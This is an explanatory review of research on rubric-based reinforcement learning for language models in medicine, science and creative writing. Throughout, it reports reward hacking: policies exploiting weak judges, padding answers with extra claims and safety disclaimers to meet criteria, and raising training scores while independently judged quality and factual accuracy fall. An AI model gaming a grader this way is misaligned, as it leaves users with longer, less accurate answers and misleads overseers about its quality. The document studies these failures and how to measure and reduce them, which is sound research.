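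The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each of two domains, medicine and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. All other settings were the same within each domain. Training used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of model-generated rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the results but took no part in training.

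Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in its domain. The researchers looked for newly credited criteria, which the training judge passed at the current checkpoint but had failed at the previous one. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A new credit counts toward the rate only if every panel model rejects it, so the researchers regard the rate as a conservative estimate. A rate of zero means that each new credit is accepted by at least one model.

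| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Final answer length, as a multiple of the original | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Change in overall quality on a seven-point scale, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

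Most of the weak judge's new credits were eventually wrong by the panel's standard, while the strong judge's rate of wrong new credits stayed much lower and did not trend upward. Larger policies had the same problem. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak judge and models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rising rate could mean that the policy was learning to mislead the judge, but a growing share of new credits would also be errors if the policy had stopped improving and the judge's verdicts varied at random between checkpoints. Other measurements make random variation a less likely explanation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training score kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score similarly rose from 21.4 to a peak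 of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 at step 450. The run with the strong judge ended at 31.6. Training with the weak judge therefore raised the HealthBench score, but continuing past step 200 lost about a fifth of the gain.

The panel is not a perfect standard. On criteria that human experts had labeled, its members reached macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures. The strong judge scored about 80 in both domains, so some of its disagreements with the panel may not be mistakes. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two judges were only four to six points apart on existing answers, but the difference between them was very large once a policy trained against each one.

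### When to stop training

A panel of frontier models is expensive to consult, and the training score gives no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measurement that uses only the policy. The policy first answers a prompt x with its rubric C visible. The team then compares how probable that answer y is with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C) ] per token

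A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric makes no difference, because the policy already writes the kind of answer the rubric describes. The gap starts well below zero and moves closer to it as the policy improves, but under a weak judge it later stalls or widens again. Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score did.

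In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.25 on medical prompts, but 0.75 when the model could read the rubric. No trained version came close to 0.75 without the rubric. Part of the gain may come from copying, since many medical criteria state the fact that the answer should contain.

### How the judges went wrong

Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

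The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each error for one of the study's criteria. That criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

| Error | Share | Example from the study | With the pregnancy criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion required three items with an explanation of each, and the judge accepted a few examples | The answer gives the change in volume but not the hemodilution |
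| Filling in what the answer leaves out | 34.6% | The criterion required a recommendation and its reason, and the judge accepted the recommendation alone | The answer says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the cause |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The judge treated a related concept as the one the criterion named | The answer says that total blood volume increases |

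The first kind of error occurred even though the instructions told the judge to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting multi-part criteria would prevent many of these errors but require more verdicts per answer. The strong judge made about one seventh as many errors as the weak one, with the types of error in almost the same proportions.

### Higher scores and worse answers

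A judge that made no mistakes would still reward whatever meets the rubric. For example, the panel compared the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 test prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts.

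| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the scale for factual correctness, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the fall of 0.85 corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer.

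These judges did not see the rubrics, but their instructions listed the five specific qualities and directed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical answers, but it works against the style the trained model had learned. A judge without this instruction might have preferred the untrained model less often. The judgments of all three panel models still showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

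Training with the strong judge also made the science model's answers worse overall, but much less so than in medicine. GPT-5.4 rated the trained science model's answers above the untrained model's in 37.6% of comparisons.

### What the rubrics reward

The researchers explain this by the balance between two kinds of criteria. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false claim. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the mistakes it could make.

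Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight, with specific factual statements alone accounting for 49.4%. Absence-based criteria accounted for 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and an answer can easily earn points for these by adding a sentence that tells the reader to consult a doctor.

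A small calculation shows the incentive. Suppose a policy can add a statement that has a probability p of meeting a criterion with weight w, and a probability e of being false. If the rubric takes away v points for a false statement, adding it raises the expected score whenever

p × w > e × v

With no penalty for that mistake, v is zero, and the policy gains from adding any statement that might match a criterion. The average answer in this run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

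To see how errors accumulated, the team counted factual claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints. It compared each prompt only with itself over time, because hard prompts have both low scores and many errors. When an answer met more presence-based criteria than usual for its prompt, it tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). This suggests that answers gained errors mainly because they contained more claims, each about as reliable as before.

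This evidence is correlational. Presence-based scores, length and errors rose together, and the mechanism is plausible, but the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the harm disappears. They also trained each combination of domain and judge only once, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the contrast. They did not rule out other contributing causes, such as the use of a weighted sum.

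HealthBench offers a partial check because its criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The two kinds of judging conflicted less there, and overall quality fell by only 0.24. The researchers suggest that the better balance explains this. But the same trained model wrote the answers in both tests, and the judges who rated quality never saw the criteria, so the balance can't have affected their ratings. Differences between the prompts are a more likely cause, since answers to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7.

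The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 as its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's length formula would subtract 8.2 points for the added text, reducing the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. The formula is based on OpenAI's own models and may not fit this one exactly, but length appears to account for most of the gain.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

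*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in medical rubrics by putting a mistake into an answer and checking whether its score falls. It tests 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Another model then inserted a single error without seeing the rubric and left the rest of the text unchanged. In one example, the altered answer gives a dose a hundred times too high and receives the same score as the safe one.

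The team used three benchmarks, with 500 questions from HealthBench. On all three, a tie between the original and the altered answer was the most common result. The researchers summarize each benchmark as

AUROC = (share of pairs where the original scores higher) + ½ × (share of ties)

A rubric that always detected the error would score 1, and one that never did would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, so the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered one. HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5. Its questions averaged only 2.16 criteria, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench, so its rubrics covered fewer facts.

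Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the inserted error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed most strongly about some of the errors that rubrics were worst at detecting, such as wrong doses and numerical thresholds. Rubrics were better at detecting mistakes a doctor can anticipate, such as telling someone with urgent symptoms to wait.

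Specific criteria helped only when they mentioned the fact that a false answer misstated. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts. On the hardest pairs, AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding irrelevant criteria to a rubric made no difference.

The experiment is a limited guide to training because the team inserted the errors deliberately, and real mistakes may be easier or harder to detect. No one verified that o3's original answers were free of errors, either. Still, a policy trained on such rubrics would lose no reward for many mistakes that doctors consider important.

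Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each known type of error, caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the judge's training data ended. The second split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. On 380 pairs with tied scores, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and the team could not tell how many of those were genuine mistakes. If many were false alarms, using this method as a reward might teach a policy to say very little.

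Changing the weights is a simpler response. *MedUPS* (2026) describes a reward for diagnosing uncommon cases in which a judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four general criteria:

reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

An answer is "grounded" if the evidence in the case supports it and the model has not invented any findings. Correctness and grounding together hold five sevenths of the weight and completeness only one seventh, so a policy gains little by listing every possibility. The judge can assess correctness because it sees what happened next in the case. The team chose the weights in advance and did not compare them with others, so the benefit of this balance is unknown.

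### Models that doctors helped to train or test

Physicians have contributed to medical rubric training by improving the criteria and by rating answers. The work on criteria is easier to evaluate. After collecting physicians' preferences, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each of the 7,034 questions, and physicians revised the drafts until two physicians approved each one. The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different versions of the rubrics.

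| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from general principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Written from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

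The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. Unrevised drafts produced most of the gain on HealthBench Hard. Physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on the full benchmark and 6.9 on reasoning, but lowered the safety score by 3.6. The revisions took 632 hours of physicians' time and cost about $15,000, or roughly five minutes and $2 per rubric.

The "principles" are 119 general statements that the team and its physicians distilled from the revised rubrics. Under one of them, the model should state its limits and avoid a definite diagnosis when a case needs an in-person examination. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into a rubric for each new question. This worked about as well as revising every rubric separately, so the team could apply the physicians' knowledge to many more questions with little extra effort.

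In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated rubric criteria without knowing their source and found those based on agreement between several models more clinically relevant than those from a single model. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which presents a medical model with 32 billion parameters, checked its rubric generator against criteria that medical experts had selected. Better criteria should help, but neither comparison shows whether patients would receive better advice.

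Rubrics can also be based on hospital records. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) divided the record of each hospital stay into an earlier part, which the model being trained could see, and a later part, which it could not. A model with access to both parts wrote a question, such as whether to adjust a drug dose, and a rubric based on what the care team did next. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to the hospital within two years, so that the recorded care would be a reasonable example to follow. Even so, the care team's decision is not always the only good one.

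On new cases, Qwen3-8B scored 75.3% before rubric training and 78.0% after it. Merging the trained model's weights with the original's raised the score to 84.9%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5, so most of the improvement came from merging. The final model's largest advantage over GPT-5 was in completeness, at 21 points, and its answers averaged about 8,300 characters to GPT-5's 3,000. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to a reward that encourages exhaustive lists of clinical steps. Four physicians revised rubrics, graded answers and compared pairs of answers without knowing their source, and the team used their verdicts to assess model judges. A public hospital has used the system to draft patient notes for more than six months, which shows that it is practical to run but does not measure the quality of its advice.

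In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on questions about the heart and raised its accuracy on HealthBench's heart-related criteria from 36.2% to 50.2%. An independent clinician rated 61% of the trained model's responses clinically acceptable, 63% ready for patients and fewer than 2% unsafe. Such ratings can show what training changed only if the clinician also rates the untrained model's answers in the same way.

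*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with physicians. One group of doctors wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and another group compared them with answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the human writers and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This is good evidence that a model can score well on physician-written rubrics and also satisfy physicians. It is weaker evidence about the effects of rubric rewards, because OpenAI describes using rubrics to measure its models but does not specify what reward it trained them on.

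## Science

What a rubric can contribute in science depends on how much is known about the correct answer. When a physics problem has one final answer, a program can check it, so a rubric can only add a judgment of the reasoning. When the task is to explain something or summarize the literature, the rubric lists the facts that a good answer should contain. Open research work, such as planning a study or writing a report from many sources, may have no known answer, so a rubric can at most describe what careful work would include.

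### Problems with one final answer

Models have become very good at well-defined calculations. In February 2025, the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) were still mostly unsolved. By October 2026, an AI agent using GPT-6 Astra could solve 49 of the 50 unpublished calculations from current research in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. *TheoPhysEval* avoided using judges for scoring. If the natural answer was a formula, it asked for numerical values instead, because a model comparing formulas could make mistakes.

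The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues describes "spurious reasoning", in which a model reaches the right answer through flawed logic. An exact check of the final number gives such a solution full reward, and it gives nothing to a solution that goes wrong only in the last line.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B and had a model judge every step. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. Because GRPO applies one advantage to a whole solution, it reinforces the wrong steps in solutions with right answers and discourages the right steps in solutions with wrong answers.

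The SRaR method scores each step of a solution separately. GPT-5 solves a training problem several times, then compares its correct and flawed solutions to write a short rubric. The rubric lists recommended steps, common mistakes and sometimes a clever shortcut. In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the two equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The rubric lists multiplying, expanding and subtracting the 2 as recommended steps, and forgetting the 2 as a mistake.

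The recommended steps add a total of 0.8 points, and the mistakes deduct a total of 1.0. A solution that multiplies correctly but then omits the 2 gets about 0.27 for its first step and loses 1.0 on its second. An exact check would show only that 12 is the wrong answer.

A judge decides which rubric items apply to a solution and which step each one concerns. For every token in step k, the advantage is

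(o − mean of o) / (standard deviation of o) + (dₖ − mean of dₖ) / (standard deviation of dₖ)

where o depends mainly on whether the final answer is right and dₖ is the number of rubric points for step k. The means and standard deviations come from the other sampled solutions to the same problem as well as this one. The second term compares a solution's second step with the second steps of the others, which is a rough comparison if the solutions take different routes.

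| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Exact check, with the DAPO recipe | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric score for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The figures are averages over six mathematics tests with exact answers. Most of the improvement came from the exact check. Scoring whole solutions with a rubric added less than 2 points, and scoring each step added about 3 more.

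There is less evidence that the reasoning became sounder. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a judge rated 85.2% of steps correct after training with step scoring, 80.8% after training with whole-solution scoring and 60.8% before training. All 14 solutions that reached the right answer after step scoring had only correct steps, but so did all four from the untrained model. As a side effect, whole-solution scoring increased the average number of self-correcting phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4, and many solutions ran out of space while revising the same step. With step scoring, the average rose only to 14.8.

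Xie and colleagues also found gains on three of four coding tests, but they did not test the method on science. They note that science problems often lack clear boundaries between steps.

### A right answer by an unlisted route

A problem with one answer can have several good solutions, which complicates scoring steps but not scoring final answers. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to write 7 to 10 criteria from a reference answer and mark critical facts or steps as "essential". The steps of the reference method can then become requirements, like the field names in the web-form example.

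Suppose the question asks how much kinetic energy a proton needs to create an antiproton by hitting another proton at rest. Four particles, each with mass m, must come out: the two original protons, a new proton and the antiproton. The reference solution uses a quantity that is the same for every observer, the square of the total energy minus c² times the square of the total momentum. If the moving proton has energy E and momentum p, this quantity is (E + mc²)² − p²c² before the collision. At the lowest possible energy, the four particles move off together, so it is (4mc²)² afterward. Setting the two values equal gives E = 7mc². Subtracting the proton's rest energy leaves 6mc², or about 5.6 GeV.

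A rubric based on this solution might have three criteria:

- The answer gives a threshold of about 5.6 GeV (weight 1.0).
- It writes the invariant quantity for the two protons before the collision (0.7).
- It sets that quantity equal to (4mc²)² (0.7).

Another solution uses the reference frame in which the two protons approach each other at equal speed. The four particles then end up at rest, so each proton needs an energy of 2mc². The ratio of each proton's energy to mc² is therefore γ = 2. In the target proton's frame, this ratio for the other proton is 2γ² − 1 = 7, so its kinetic energy is again 6mc².

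This solution is correct, but it meets only the first criterion and scores 1.0 / 2.4 = 0.42. A solution that follows the listed route but makes an algebra mistake in the last line meets the other two and scores 1.4 / 2.4 = 0.58. If these were the only two solutions in the group, GRPO would make the wrong one more likely, while an exact check would do the opposite.

People who grade physics usually know how to handle this. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), human markers gave full credit to valid alternative methods that showed enough reasoning. Instructions for model judges try to reproduce the practice in several ways:

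- *QED-Nano* (2026), which concerns mathematical proofs, has the judge match each step of a different valid method to the rubric item with the same logical role.
- *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) grades each solution with both a fixed and a flexible rubric and keeps the higher score, which brought grades closer to those of teaching assistants.
- *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter. It gives no credit for an incompletely justified alternative step, and an alternative may not contradict key facts in the reference solution.

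A better criterion would also help. Both solutions to the antiproton problem use the fact that the four particles move together at the threshold, so a criterion requiring that fact would give both the same credit.

The rule against contradicting the reference solution assumes that the reference is right. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had written the problems. The experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. A training reward based on the original answer key would have penalized the model for correct answers. Experts can investigate every disagreement in a set of 50 problems, but training sets often contain thousands.

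The judge also needs more knowledge to accept other methods. It can apply the original three criteria just by comparing the solution with the rubric, but to credit the second solution, it must verify that 2γ² − 1 is the right formula. A judge that can't do this might reject the formula because it is unfamiliar, or accept an invented one because it leads to 5.6 GeV.

When a final answer is available, the reward can include an exact check of it, separate from the rubric. SRaR does this, so a correct solution gets credit for its answer whatever its method. The rubric can still penalize individual steps, however, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may underrepresent valid alternative strategies.

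### Explanations and literature answers

A scientific explanation can be worded in many ways, but the facts in it can be right or wrong. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to turn about 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered the questions without seeing the passages. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, saw both the passage and the rubric, including a list of expected keywords.

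On questions left out of training, the untrained model scored 26.1% of the available points. A version trained to imitate answers based on the same documents scored 41.8%, and the version trained with GRPO on the rubrics scored 71.7%. However, the judge used in training also graded the test, and the team had no human ratings to compare it with. The main run also had no length penalty, so the model may have learned to mention more of the expected terms. The judge scored it close to GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger model that wrote the rubrics, but the two are unlikely to be that close in scientific knowledge.

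Four tests with fixed answers give a more independent measure.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 | +0.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 | +2.8 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2 | 33.9 | +8.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA Main) | 24.2 | 32.3 | +8.1 |

The science gains are the largest, but the untrained model did no better than guessing among the four options in each GPQA question. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 0.25 + 0.75k, so a score of 33.9% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers. The two GPQA results are also not independent, because one test contains the other.

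Even this improvement probably doesn't reflect new scientific knowledge. The policy never had access to the source passages, so it could learn a fact from them only if it happened to write that fact and the judge rewarded it. Bhattarai and colleagues expect training to transfer habits, such as precision and step-by-step justification, more than facts. A chance-level score may also understate a model's knowledge, for example if the model often fails to settle on one option. The team didn't run these four tests on the version trained by imitation, so it isn't clear that the gains required a rubric reward. All the results come from one training run.

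Gains were much smaller in another study, which used a different judge for evaluation than for training. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models on the science prompts from Mahmoud and colleagues' study of judge errors. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in that study, again scored the answers in training, but GPT-5.4 graded the final results. Scores rose by 1.7 to 3.9 points on new prompts from the same collection and by 1.5 to 11.3 points on ResearchQA, a test about research literature. The average gain overall was 4.5 points. The data and models also differed from those of Bhattarai and colleagues, so the change of judge is only one possible reason for the smaller gains.

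As in medicine, the untrained models did far better when they could read the rubric before answering, here by 31 to 35 points. The team's own method uses that difference by having a frozen copy of the model read the rubric and training the policy, which doesn't see it, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. This raised science scores by an average of 4.9 points without a judge in training, while GRPO needed about 1.6 million judge calls. The method avoids mistakes by the judge, but the policy would still learn any mistakes in the rubric.

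### Research plans

The best test of a research plan is to carry it out, but that is too slow and expensive for training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead created rubrics from published papers. For each paper, Llama 4 Maverick wrote up to three sets, each containing a research goal, a rubric and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the best set and reduced its rubric to ten criteria. A frozen copy of the policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the plans. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary effort. Training had made plans much longer in early experiments, so the team penalized plans over 750 words.

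One goal was to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeat stated requirements, such as full automation. Others look like features of the published solution, such as learning by trial and error and comparing successive versions to decide when to stop. A good plan that takes another approach could fail them, just as the second antiproton solution does. Even so, experts rated 84% of the criteria in the study as at least necessary for a good plan.

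The study has unusually strong evidence that training improved the model's plans. The team recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes per assessment.

| Question | Share favoring the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
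| More likely to lead to good results | 73.4% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also graded plans against the rubrics, which may have influenced their overall preferences. They still noticed that the trained model's plans were more complicated, a drawback that the rubric score did not reflect.

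The gains also held under stronger judges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 used the same kind of rubric to score plans in machine learning, medicine and recent preprints, and on average they rated the trained models higher in all three areas. Goel and colleagues report a relative improvement of 12–22% in their summary and 10–15% in their detailed results. The judges are less reliable on individual plans, where their majority preference agreed only weakly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.297).

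A policy trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and did better on preprints than the policy trained on preprints. This suggests that the policies mostly learned general planning habits, since medical facts would help little with a machine-learning experiment.

After about 120 training steps, the training judge's scores became misleading: they kept rising, while Claude Sonnet 4's scores began to diverge from them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker training judge to overrate them. The training judge's efficiency ratings rose while Claude's fell, and Claude's ratings fit the experts' view that the plans were less feasible. The team used the version from step 100 for its main results.

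In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, both the goal-specific criteria and the general guidelines helped. Rubric training raised the share of criteria the model's plans met from 12.0% to 29.7%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. The share was 20.9% when the model was trained without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the model to imitate the reference plans lowered its score to 3.4%. The reference plans themselves met only 24.1% of the criteria, because Llama 4 Maverick had left out many details when summarizing the papers.

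### Research reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria for each question from search results. At every training step, it also compared the trained model's reports and the sources retrieved for them, then added criteria that rewarded useful new information or penalized undesirable behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look more precise. The system kept the criteria that best separated the current reports, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports against them.

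The policy had already learned from 16,000 examples by GPT-5, so the table shows what the rubric training added.

| Test | Before rubric training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| ResearchQA (scholarly questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepResearchBench (general topics) | 39.0 | 45.4 |

All four tests use rubrics that people wrote or verified. Three sets of short questions with known answers give some evidence that doesn't depend on rubrics. Average accuracy on them rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, although this stage of training used only questions that need long answers. The gains didn't depend on a strong training judge. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, wrote the criteria and judged answers against them, the average over the four report tests rose from 53.9 to 58.3 in 1,000 steps. With the GPT models instead, it reached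 59.6.

Basing rubrics on search results improved scores, but mostly on one test. In a comparison of fixed rubrics over 500 steps, general criteria barely changed the average score, from 54.7 before training to 54.8. Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote without searching raised it to 55.6, and criteria based on search results raised it to 56.7. With the search-based criteria, the ScholarQA score rose by 9.4 points, while scores on the other tests changed by between −1.7 and +0.4. Adding new criteria during a longer run raised scores by up to 2 more points.

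The team also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu did better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools, but systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts the experts wanted. DR Tulu's advantage over Qwen3-8B may come partly from the GPT-5 examples, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

### Whole research projects

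Carrying out a project is much harder for current models than solving a defined problem. In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. An agent receives a broad goal, chooses its methods, produces numerical results and writes a paper. No model in any configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%), while GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the calculations collected by Chandra and colleagues.

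The scoring combines exact checks with criteria written by the physicists who did the original research. An attempt scores zero unless its numbers pass the checks and its work meets every "blocker", a criterion essential to scientific validity. The other criteria count only after that, so good writing can't make up for a wrong result, as it could if the score were a weighted sum.

Reviewers looked for exact checks with unjustifiably narrow tolerances, which can fail an agent that used a correct physical model. They also screened out uninformative criteria, which they considered typical of AI-written rubrics. The judge is an agent that reads the paper, the code and the record of the work, because the paper alone may not reveal that a result was invented. Even a capable judge can be biased. Claude Opus 5.5 graded other Claude models more leniently when it replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

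You and colleagues use these rules only for evaluation. If the rules were used as a training reward, even the best model would get zero for nearly three quarters of its attempts, which is the usual drawback of all-or-nothing scoring.

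## Creative writing

A program can check the numbers in a physics project, but very little in a short story is right or wrong in that sense. A rubric for fiction mostly lists qualities, such as a coherent plot, believable characters and vivid detail. A story can have all of them and still be dull, partly because the qualities affect one another. A surprising ending works only if earlier events set it up, and a page of sensory detail can ruin a chase scene. When the reward is a weighted sum of separate scores, a surprising ending adds the same amount whatever came before it.

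Some writing tests limit how much a story's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses one called the LechMazur benchmark, which averages the square roots of a story's marks and then squares the result. Two equally weighted marks of 9 and 1 give ((3 + 1) / 2)² = 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The formula still doesn't account for cases where two good qualities spoil each other.

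Originality is harder still to put in a rubric. If the rubric rewards a specific idea, such as a narrator who turns out to be dead, the idea stops being original once every story is rewarded for using it. A general criterion such as "presents fresh ideas" avoids this problem, but the judge must decide what is fresh without seeing the thousands of other stories the model would write for similar requests.

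A fixed list of criteria also pushes stories toward one style, because an ordinary rubric score doesn't reward a story for differing from the rest. If atmospheric stories score slightly higher than dry comic ones, training will gradually replace the comic ones, even if readers like both. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that many rubrics in effect describe one ideal answer, and that no fixed rubric can anticipate which qualities will matter in each comparison. In their system, the judge identifies how two answers differ, then writes criteria for those differences and rates the pair on each from −2 to 2. Programs separately check hard constraints such as word counts.

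### A fixed rubric in fiction

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using 200 prompts and 13 general criteria. The first criterion is that the story includes everything the prompt requires. Later ones cover plot, character, tension and dialogue, and the last covers originality. As a baseline, the team gave the judge all 13 criteria and used its single score for each story as the reward.

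The training score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not improve as much. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares two models' stories written for the same prompt, the trained model beat the untrained one in 57.5% of comparisons. Across five runs, the win rate leveled off early, at around 55–65%.

The writing also lost variety. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell to 73% of its starting value. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. One story has stray symbols in place of the number of years a reporter had spent on local oddities.

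A separate experiment shows that this can happen even with a sensible criterion. The team trained several models for 200 steps on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Each model kept improving on its criterion throughout, but the overall quality of the stories rose until about step 100 and then declined.

### Adding criteria one at a time

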